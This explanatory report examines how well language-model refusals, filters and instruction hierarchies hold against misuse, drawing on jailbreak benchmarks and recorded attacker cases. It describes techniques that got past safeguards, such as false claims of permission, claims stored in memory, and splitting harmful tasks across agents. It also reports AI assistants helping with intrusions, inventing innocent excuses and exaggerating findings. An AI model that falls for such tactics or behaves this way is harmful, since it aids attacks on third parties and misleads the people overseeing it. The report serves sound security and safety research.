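Training has made models considerably more resistant to hidden instructions. OpenAI reports that resistance in its internal tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. But on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario still succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases. That rate may be acceptable for an assistant that summarises newsletters, but probably not for one that can make bank transfers after reading messages from strangers.

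Text that claims authority reaches the model in the same form as text from someone who has that authority. The evidence here is mostly about third parties, but this property also helps malicious users.

### Claims of permission

Many real attackers have used this. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, examines prompt logs and other files from attackers' machines. The attackers had used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini to write malicious software, run frauds and look for security flaws.

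Talos found that most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or technical tricks. Some attackers claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. Others described the work as a capture-the-flag exercise (a hacking contest on practice systems) or a bug bounty (in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws). One operator, working in Chinese, repeatedly called the task a contest while using an AI assistant to get into live surveillance-camera services. The assistant performed more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions.

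Another operator wanted to send real messages to a huge collection of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The AI objected that the recipients had no relationship with the sender and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to past users of the operator's own site, the AI withdrew its objection entirely and invented an innocent explanation for the datasets' names, which pointed to other companies.

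The AI accepted a claim it could not check, and it explained away contrary evidence already in the conversation. Better training might correct the second mistake by teaching a model to give more weight to contradictions, but it cannot help much when a claim is false and nothing in the text contradicts it.

Bayes' rule makes the limit exact. If O is the odds that a user is malicious before the user claims to have permission, the odds afterwards are

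O × P(claim | malicious) / P(claim | legitimate)

If malicious and legitimate users are equally likely to claim that their work is authorised, the claim provides no evidence about which kind of user is making it. Attackers who find that the claim works have good reason to keep making it. Honest users also cannot count on being believed. In the cyber-defence competition that *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined, models kept refusing legitimate requests even when users said the work was authorised.

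Models sometimes asked for proof of authorisation. Cisco Talos recovered 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking operator who may have been doing some legitimate security work. In one, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In others, the operator only claimed to own the site, and the model then attacked its passwords. Asking for a document is sensible, but a letter of authorisation is also just text, and the model can't contact the company named in it to check.

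Attackers can also store a claim of authorization in an assistant's long-term memory so that they don't have to argue for it in every session. One fraudster did this with the claim that all targets had prior approval, and the assistant then started each new session with that claim in place.

An operator can give the model information that the user cannot forge. For example, Astra has a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI has flagged as high-risk, which rules out most dual-use hacking help. The model still refuses the requests, but another layer assesses the account. Identity checks can supply similar information about legitimate users.

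In an interview for IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos researcher Biasini was asked whether attackers would always find a way to misuse models and answered, "It's really tough, honestly, to see a path forward."

### A harmful task in harmless parts

An attacker may not need to lie if each request is acceptable on its own. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine permissible steps from several sessions, accounts, products and tools into something harmful. The company therefore assesses the risk of whole operations as well as single requests. The worst scenarios in the threat model are a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

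An attacker can divide a task into requests that each score below the filter's threshold, even though a description of the whole task would score far above it. The model can make the same error for the same reason, since people scan networks, test passwords and sort tables for legitimate purposes every day.

Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt described the problem early in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). They considered an attacker who gives the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that often does not refuse them. In their experiments, combining models this way produced insecure code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts far more often than either model did alone.

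This failure differs from a jailbreak because the capable model never receives a request it ought to refuse, so even perfect refusals would not prevent the misuse. A developer could prevent it only by making the model refuse harmless work or by learning from another source what the work is for.

Cisco Talos found a toolkit, which it calls Hephaestus, that divided intrusions among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, none of which had the full objective. Its instructions also favoured neutral wording. Its operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused.

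The best-documented case is an older one, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software then divided the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

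Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for two to six hours on extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

Splitting the work probably does not explain everything. In that database example, Claude created a hidden account for later access. It also sorted the stolen records by their value as intelligence, which is hard to explain as a routine security test. Claude kept its working context for days at a time, so it had more information than a single isolated request would provide. A model with better judgement might have stopped at this point, so the case is partly an argument for better refusals.

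The sustained activity eventually exposed the operation. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, a pattern that account records can show but a single message cannot. Anthropic also mentions an obstacle unrelated to safeguards. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its work.

### Retraining and quicker repairs

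When a developer discovers a new jailbreak, it can retrain the model or change a safeguard around it, such as a filter. Retraining changes the weights that produce all of the model's behaviour, so the developer has to check that the model still writes good code, answers harmless medical questions and refuses what it refused before. A bad filter update may block legitimate requests, but it will not change the model's own abilities.

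Anthropic's response to the espionage campaign is consistent with this. During a ten-day investigation, the company banned accounts as it identified them. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection. Anthropic does not mention retraining Claude in describing its response, but it also gives no timings for the classifier updates, so this is weak evidence about whether updating classifiers is faster than retraining.

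Some filters also take time to replace. OpenAI has to train and tune new activation classifiers for each new model, because internal states differ between models. The premise is more convincing for urgent repairs between releases, when a developer can narrow what a filter allows while preparing better training examples. Of the five premises, this one has the least published evidence, although it is the only one that favours filters in particular.

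### What the misuse cases cannot show

All these cases come from attackers who left evidence behind, so the sample leans towards people who were careless and who persisted until they got help. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study had accidentally exposed their files online. People who gave up after a refusal would probably never have set up a server for Talos to find, and careful attackers are likely to be missing too.

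To estimate how often refusals fail, a researcher would need to know

failures / (failures + refusals that held)

The recovered cases include some of the failures but very few of the refusals that held. Talos concludes that most of the attackers got models to comply, but this counts attackers rather than attempts, so someone who succeeded after 20 refusals counts the same as someone who succeeded immediately.

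Talos also uses "guardrails" to mean a product's protections in general. When a commercial coding assistant helped an attacker, the request had got past both the model's trained refusals and any filters the product applied. The logs are therefore evidence against those filters as well as the refusals.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents a selection of the most notable and novel operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, not a sample of typical misuse. Only one case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The reason may be that those models have better protections, that fewer attackers had access to them, or that Anthropic has not yet detected the misuse, but the published cases are not enough to tell which.

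Leading products, in ordinary use, have given harmful help to people who only made a false claim. Developers do not need to know exactly how often this happens to conclude that refusals alone are not enough for the most dangerous capabilities.

### What refusals still contribute

If a developer dropped refusals altogether, trained the model to be as helpful as possible, and left blocking to filters, security would depend entirely on those filters. Most of the same premises apply to filters, and a model with no tendency to withhold anything would fully answer any request they missed.

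Refusals also do some things better than filters, because the model already has to read the whole conversation to answer. A filter can read it too, but that takes extra computation. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to find messages about biology or hacking, and sends only those to a slower model that reasons about whether the answer is dangerous. If the classifier misses a message, the slower model never checks it.

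The model can also help with part of a request and refuse the rest. When an apparent novice asked for tests of a company's systems, one of the models in the Talos logs offered to verify certain flaws without changing anything, but declined to create or delete data on the live system. A filter that only compares a score with a threshold could only have passed or withheld the whole answer.

Refusing a harmful task at the start also stops an agent before it acts. OpenAI's new monitor for Astra, which looks for agents acting outside their instructions, runs alongside the agent's work and can pause or end a conversation. However, OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

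A model also keeps its trained behaviour wherever it runs, while the protections around it vary. OpenAI does not apply the Astra monitor to its Chat Completions programming interface. On another interface, it monitors certain requests but cannot link them together or pause the conversation automatically. Small companies such as the help-desk supplier described earlier may have little protection beyond refusal training.

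Even a late or imperfect refusal can hinder an attacker. One person in the Talos study appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions and wanted software to flood targets with traffic from them. The model accepted that the software was for testing the person's own network and built a basic version. It began to object only when the real purpose became apparent, after the tool already existed. But the person knew little about programming and had to keep arguing with the model to repair or improve the tool. Cisco Talos regards that constant effort as a drawback for the attacker.

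A Spanish-speaking attacker looking for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram spent a long time trying to persuade a model that resisted, then switched to an uncensored one. The new model did the work quickly, and in at least one case the attacker's agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users. The first model's refusal held, but it only delayed the attack. How much a refusal achieves depends partly on whether another model can do the same work without refusing.

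### OpenAI's investment in the model layer

OpenAI's recent releases show that a company with extensive filters can still find it worthwhile to improve refusals. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company significantly strengthened the protections around the model for GPT-5.6, adding activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse and improving its coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated red-teaming had found. For Astra, it built on those protections and also invested further in the model layer. It also worked on protections that consider several conversations together, which partly addresses task splitting.

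Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

The model's own refusals had room to improve. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Astra also did better on biology requests, although it was slightly more likely to refuse harmless ones. These scores, from OpenAI's system card, measure the model's responses without the surrounding monitors.

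| Biology requests | What the score measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use | Safe response | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Harmless | No over-refusal | 0.989 | 0.978 |

OpenAI did not relax the other layers in return. At launch, it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and warned customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It also argues that monitors for unauthorised actions cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. It wants future models to behave well enough that they never trigger those monitors.

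### What official guidance asks for

Three widely used sources of guidance each recommend several protections, but they differ in how much attention they give trained behaviour. One comes from a government agency, one supports compliance with European law, and one comes from a non-profit security organisation.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* dates the third version to 4 August 2026. OWASP (2026) announced it on 2 September, together with a new standard for controlling agents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

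The full ranking in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* puts disclosure of sensitive information second and "excessive agency", which means giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires, third. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that excessive agency was sixth in the previous edition. Weak refusals have no category of their own. The 2025 edition treated jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection and recommended limits on the model's behaviour, along with filters, minimal permissions, human approval for risky actions and regular attack tests.

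The NCSC's advice is the most sceptical about training. David C accepts that training and clearer marking of data can make attacks less likely to succeed, but warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Blocking known bad phrases is also a poor defence, since an attacker can always reword them. David C recommends that designers concentrate instead on deterministic safeguards outside the model. For example, an agent's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so an agent reading a stranger's email would lose access to sensitive tools. David C also recommends logging failed actions, because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

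The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, those that could cause large-scale harm. The chapter's examples of suitable protections include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and releasing a model in stages, starting with vetted users.

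| Guidance | Main audience | Place of trained behaviour | Other protections it emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list | Teams that build applications | One measure among several | Minimal permissions, filters, human approval |
| NCSC article | Security professionals | Lowers the chance of a successful attack | Deterministic limits, reduced privileges, logging |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Developers of the most capable models | A listed example of a suitable protection | Filters, staged access |

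Much of the difference comes from what each audience can change. A team that rents a model usually cannot retrain it, but it can decide which tools an agent may use, so OWASP and the NCSC have good reason to concentrate on permissions. The developers covered by the EU Code control the training. Under the Code, their protections should be robust to adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks, so a developer could not meet the standard by showing only that its model refuses plainly worded requests.

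## How often do refusals hold under attack?

To measure refusals alone, a tester has to switch off the filters around the model. Even then, two tests of the same model can give very different results. In OpenAI's ordinary biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a safety score of 0.943 out of 1 on severe requests. But Sol refused only 10.3% of severe biology requests that attacking models had written to get past OpenAI's earlier models.

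Both figures are accurate, but one comes from a set of requests designed to be hard. A score means little until the reader knows whether filters were running, who attacked, how many tries they had and what counted as a success.

### GPT-6 Astra and a fixed set of attacks

OpenAI's static jailbreak test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI sent the prompts straight to each tested model, without the filters and monitors used in production. Each prompt counted as one attack, which succeeded if the model gave unsafe help.

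The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol are cheaper models in the same family as Astra. GPT-6 Sol is a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol, despite the shared name.

| Category | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Severe biology | 12.1 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
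| Moderate violence | 22.3 | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Severe violence | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

Chance does not explain gaps this large. On cybersecurity, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and from 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Intervals of that width imply roughly 350 to 400 prompts in the category, so Astra gave unsafe help on about 30 of them. The intervals account for random variation in which prompts of this kind OpenAI used, but not for kinds of attack missing from the set.

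The older models scored badly largely because OpenAI's test set is full of prompts that exploit their particular weaknesses, written by attackers who were trying to defeat those models. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores do not represent their performance on ordinary traffic.

Suppose an attacking model writes 10,000 prompts, an old model refuses 95% of them, and the tester keeps the 500 that worked. Suppose a new model also refuses 95% of the original 10,000, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the old model's. On the 500 kept prompts, the new model will refuse about 475, or 95%, and the old model will refuse almost none, even though neither is better at refusing.

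OpenAI's set is less extreme than this, since GPT-5.6 Sol still refused more than half of the cybersecurity prompts. But Astra had the same kind of advantage. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the results, says Astra got to "move last".

Comparing Astra with other GPT-6 models gives some idea of how much of the improvement is real, because all of them are newer than the models the prompts were meant to defeat. On high-risk biology, Luna refused 73.8% of the attacks, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and Astra 97.3%. Being newer than the prompts' targets cannot explain Astra's lead, since the other two share that advantage.

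On cybersecurity, Luna, the smallest of the three models, refused more attacks than GPT-6 Sol did. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. Every prompt in a static jailbreak set asks for something harmful, so a model that refused everything would score 100%.

### What the held-out attacker adds

Astra could also have scored well by recognising the habits of the attackers it trained against, so half the prompts in each category came from an attacker that was not used in its training.

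The published scores combine the two halves, but they still limit the possible refusal rate in each. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, all its failures would be in the held-out half, where its failure rate would be double the overall rate. On high-risk biology, that worst case is 5.4%, so Astra refused at least 94.6% of the held-out prompts. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol refused at most 11.6% of them. Familiarity with the training attackers therefore cannot account for the gap between the two models in biology.

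On cybersecurity, Astra could have failed on as many as 17% of the held-out prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score of 59% is consistent with almost any result on the held-out half, so the same argument cannot establish which model did better there.

The held-out attacker makes the test more convincing, but like the other attackers, it targeted earlier GPT models. It did not receive Astra's answers and could not revise prompts that failed.

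### Old attacks and new ones

A static score is an average over existing prompts. Developers train new models to avoid known failures, so refusals of familiar attacks can improve much faster than refusals in general.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported near-perfect scores for GPT-5 on a public benchmark of known jailbreaks. Two months later, Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested. Those defences came mainly from research papers, so the finding does not contradict GPT-5's scores. But it suggests that a near-perfect score on known attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps revising their attacks.

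*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on the same targets. The researchers attacked three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) using four families of automated attack. They made hundreds of thousands of attempts, covering 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories.

All three models resisted most of the attacks. Static disguises, which alter the text of a request in a fixed way, almost always failed. Most of the successful attacks were adaptive, meaning that a program revised its request over several rounds. A test that used only static disguises would have made the models look almost invulnerable.

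If a single judge scored every attempt and wrongly labelled 1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, 200,000 failed attempts would produce about 2,000 false successes. The researchers therefore had five advanced models review every apparent success, and counted it only if at least four agreed.

If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least four of the five will count a harmless answer as a successful attack about 0.05% of the time. Requiring four votes also misses about 8% of real successes, so the rule slightly understates the danger. Judges that are all language models probably make some of the same mistakes, which makes the real panel less reliable than this calculation suggests.

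When OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, it also found that results from old attacks did not predict results from new ones. Earlier cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on a benchmark, but a search for new techniques found jailbreaks that obtained help developing exploits. OpenAI says it has since added mitigations.

Static tests are still worth running because they are cheap and developers can repeat them exactly on every version of a model. They also catch old weaknesses that return, which an attacker can exploit without any skill by copying a known jailbreak. A low score is a good reason to worry, but doing well shows only that the model resists the tested prompts and perhaps others like them.

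### Attackers who respond to the model

In OpenAI's multi-turn test, the attackers adjust their strategy after each answer. The production safeguards are again off. OpenAI derived these attackers from internal red-teaming exercises, and they differ considerably from those in Astra's training.

The grading depends on whether an answer could meaningfully help with the harmful request, so an answer that sounds cooperative but gives the attacker nothing useful is not much of a success. This avoids a common problem with tests that only check for an apology or refusal at the start of the answer.

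OpenAI reports a worst-case score, in which a single failure within the attacker's budget of n attempts counts as a defeat.

Suppose a tester tries 100 harmful requests ten times each and gets unsafe help exactly once on each of 30 requests. The attack success rate per attempt is 3%, because 30 of the 1,000 attempts worked. The model withstood all ten attempts on the other 70 requests, so its worst-case score is 70%. The worst-case score is closer to what an attacker cares about, because an attacker needs to get the instructions only once.

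A worst-case score can't be interpreted without n, the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. The score can only stay the same or fall as n grows, so a tester can make almost any model look strong by allowing few attempts or weak by allowing thousands.

Every GPT-6 model did better than the earlier models in this test, and Astra and GPT-6 Sol did best. The commentator on the system card accepts the improvement but describes the worst-case rate as "far from 100%". He or she expects that anyone determined to jailbreak Astra will manage it, though the outside monitoring may catch them.

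Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of the fixed attacks, depending on the category, but the two tests together suggest that an attacker who can respond to its answers and start again has a much better chance of succeeding.

### How small failure rates add up

A model can refuse more than nine attacks in ten and still be easy to defeat, because an attacker can try repeatedly. Astra failed on 8.5% of the static cybersecurity prompts. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, puts the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The next table applies the formula to three results from the static test.

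| Result | One attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, high-risk biology | 2.7% | 13% | 24% | 75% |
| Astra, cybersecurity | 8.5% | 36% | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity | 41% | 93% | 99% | Over 99% |

At Astra's rates, an attacker would need 8 independent attempts in cybersecurity, and 26 in biology, for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the chance that a single attempt succeeds helps most against people who give up quickly. After 50 attempts, an attacker's chance of having succeeded in cybersecurity is nearly the same for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

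(The 8.5% from Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark does not belong in this formula, because it already covers 15 attempts.)

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real attempts are not independent. One reason is that 8.5% is an average over prompts that may differ widely. If 8.5% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, someone who picks one at random and sends it ten times still has only an 8.5% chance of success.

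A less extreme case has a similar effect. If half of all attackers have a 1% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 16% chance, the average is 8.5%. After ten attempts, about 10% of the weaker attackers and 83% of the stronger ones have succeeded. That is 46% overall, compared with the 59% the formula gives for the average chance. In general, when chances differ between attackers but stay fixed across attempts, applying the formula to the average overestimates how many succeed.

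Attackers can improve their chances by learning from refusals. Suppose an attacker has an 8.5% chance of success on the first attempt and gains two percentage points after each refusal by working out why the model refused. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then about 86%. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak may also publish it, and everyone who copies it can succeed on the first try.

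Outside a test, the provider can also respond to repeated suspicious requests by tightening limits or closing the account, which makes later attempts harder.

Real attempts are far from independent, as one public contest shows. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the results of Hazard Hunt, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. In Gray Swan's contests, people try to break unnamed models for prizes, which have totaled more than $1 million over the years. In Hazard Hunt, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, a success rate of 2.8% per message.

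That is an average of more than 1,200 messages per participant. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 1,200 would have broken at least one model. Some of those who broke none may have sent only a few messages, and messages within a conversation depend on one another. Even so, skill and the reuse of working methods probably explain much of the gap between that prediction and the actual result.

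An average attack success rate overstates the danger from a typical user and understates it from an expert. Developers worried about catastrophic misuse have to consider both experts and anyone they might share a method with.

### Comparing models from different developers

A developer that tests its own model chooses the prompts, the grader and the comparison models. Independent testers give every model the same prompts, but they can rarely switch off another company's filters.

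Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index, which covered 56 models at launch. The index measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines five evaluations, four of which are based on public tests (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA). Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques.

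The company began with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias and manipulation, among other subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. The scoring is more dependable as a result, because there is little dispute about which requests a model should refuse, but the index is of little use for assessing responses to dual-use requests like the hospital technician's. Artificial Analysis plans to add more difficult harms and more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

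The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. A single number makes models easy to rank, but two models with the same score can refuse different shares of harmful requests, which is the difference that matters most to an attacker.

For example, consider a weighted average with an invented weight of 0.7 on refusals. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 92.6. A model that refuses 90% and answers 99% scores 92.7, though it gives harmful help five times as often. An application developer choosing between them would need to see the two rates separately.

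The index also treats open and closed models differently. Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their makers' own interfaces, where a filter could block a request before or after the model answered. It ran open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. The company wanted to simulate what a motivated attacker would meet, and someone who downloads a model for misuse is unlikely to install a filter. So a closed model's lead over an open one may come from better refusals, filters or both.

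For this reason, Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks at the provider's interface. The distinction does not fully reveal how the model would behave alone, because nobody knows what it would have done with a request that an input filter stopped. But it does set limits. If M is the share of harmful requests that the model refused and B is the share that the provider blocked, then with the filters off

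M ≤ the model's own refusal rate ≤ M + B

Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests, the provider's filters block another 35%, and 5% get through. The combined rate is 95%, but the model alone might refuse anywhere from 60% to 95%. Only a test without filters, such as OpenAI's tests of Astra, can narrow that range.

Blocks can distort the over-refusal score as well. The data company Scale AI publishes a leaderboard for FORTRESS, the public test on which FORTRESS-AA is based. According to Scale Labs, when a provider blocks a request, the leaderboard gives it a harm score of zero if it was harmful and does not count it as an over-refusal if it was harmless. Taken literally, these rules would give a provider that blocked everything a perfect score on both measures. They make sense for comparing models, since the model never answered the blocked requests, but they leave out the legitimate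 customer requests that providers block. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of the test and may count blocks differently.

FORTRESS also shows how much definitions of success can differ. For each harmful request, a panel of judges answers a list of yes-or-no questions about the model's response. The harm score is the percentage of questions to which most judges answer yes, and the leaderboard averages this score over all requests. An average of 10% could mean every response contained a tenth of the harmful material. It could also mean one response in ten contained all of it and the others contained none, which would be more dangerous if the attacker needed a complete answer. The 8.5% from Astra's cybersecurity test is a share of attacks, so it should not be ranked alongside FORTRESS scores.

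Gray Swan takes a simpler approach in its own benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons. It attacks each model with single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It keeps the test items private so developers cannot train on them, which removes some of the advantage Astra had in OpenAI's static test. The table gives results for three models from November 2026.

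| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan presents these as tests of how well safeguards hold, so filters may account for some of the resistance. The results are still useful for comparing what an attacker would face. A single attempt was about four times as likely to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and about twice as likely on biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a 2.9% chance of success per attempt would become about a 25% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

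The spread between models is wider still in the November contest. Participants broke the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, in 11.4%. Gray Swan counts each message in the contest as an attempt, while OpenAI counts a whole attack, which may contain many messages, as one attempt in its multi-turn test. The contest rates would therefore be higher if Gray Swan counted conversations.

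Results for open-weight models come closer to measuring refusals alone, since these models ship without a provider's filters. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them with automated single-turn and multi-turn attacks, covering both jailbreaks and prompt injection, and found vulnerabilities in all eight. The study is a year old and open-weight models have improved since, but a company that installed one of these eight without other protections would have had only the model's refusals to stop an attack.

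### Measuring effort instead of percentages

The percentage of attacks that a model refuses depends on the prompts in the test, and its worst-case score depends on the resources the attacker is given. Testers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much work a skilled attacker must do to find a jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). By the strictest standard, all of them failed. But for biological misuse, the institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

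Seven hours of expert work is not much for a government or a well-funded criminal group, but it would stop many casual users and gives a provider time to notice the attempts. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded the same result for both models and missed the improvement.

These tests covered systems with their safeguards in place, so refusal training may have contributed only part of the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks in OpenAI's static test without filters, but it withstood the attacks in a July 2026 comparison by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tested it with its full safeguards. The two tests used different attacks, and OpenAI's were designed to defeat earlier models, but much of Sol's protection probably came from the safeguards around the model.

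## What do system prompts and filters add?

A system prompt gives a model further instructions, which it might not follow, whereas a filter can withhold an answer the model has already written.

### Which instructions outrank which

A shop may use a system prompt to tell its assistant to discuss only orders, and a customer may tell the same assistant to forget that rule. The model needs a way to decide which instruction to follow, and early chatbots mostly lacked one. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared them to a computer that runs every program with full privileges, because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. The paper proposed ranking instructions by their source.

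Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order that OpenAI now uses:

system > developer > user > tool

The system message comes from OpenAI and the developer message from the company that built the application. Tool messages contain whatever the model reads through its tools, such as web pages and search results. (The application developer's system prompt is therefore the "developer message" in OpenAI's terms.)

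The rule for resolving conflicts uses sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the set of answers that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one answer, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model follows a lower-priority instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-priority one. Suppose a developer limits a help-desk assistant to office software. If a user asks for answers in Spanish, the assistant complies, because it can discuss office software in Spanish. It ignores a request for a program that attacks a server, because writing one would break the developer's limit.

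The rule has a gap, because a web page might tell an agent to forward the user's files when nothing the developer or the user wrote forbids it. On a literal reading, the agent should then obey the web page. Wallace and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to ignore every instruction it found on a website.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* divides the rules behind refusals into hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. For example, a user cannot override the rule against helping to make a bomb, but can override the default against abuse by asking the model for a good-natured roasting. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to follow developers' and users' instructions unless they fell into specific categories that required a refusal or a safe partial answer.

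OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI still sets the boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new part explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This could help a model notice that a claim of permission contradicts something the user said earlier. It could also help attackers like the fraudster in the Talos study, who stored a false claim of permission in an assistant's memory.

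### How a model learns the order

Wallace and colleagues built training examples with compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different levels. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest level. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never read the lower-level instruction, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed.

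"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, on examples that teach it to follow the system prompt when a user's message conflicts with it. The training improved the model's defence against people trying to extract the system prompt by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. The model also ignored or refused more harmless requests.

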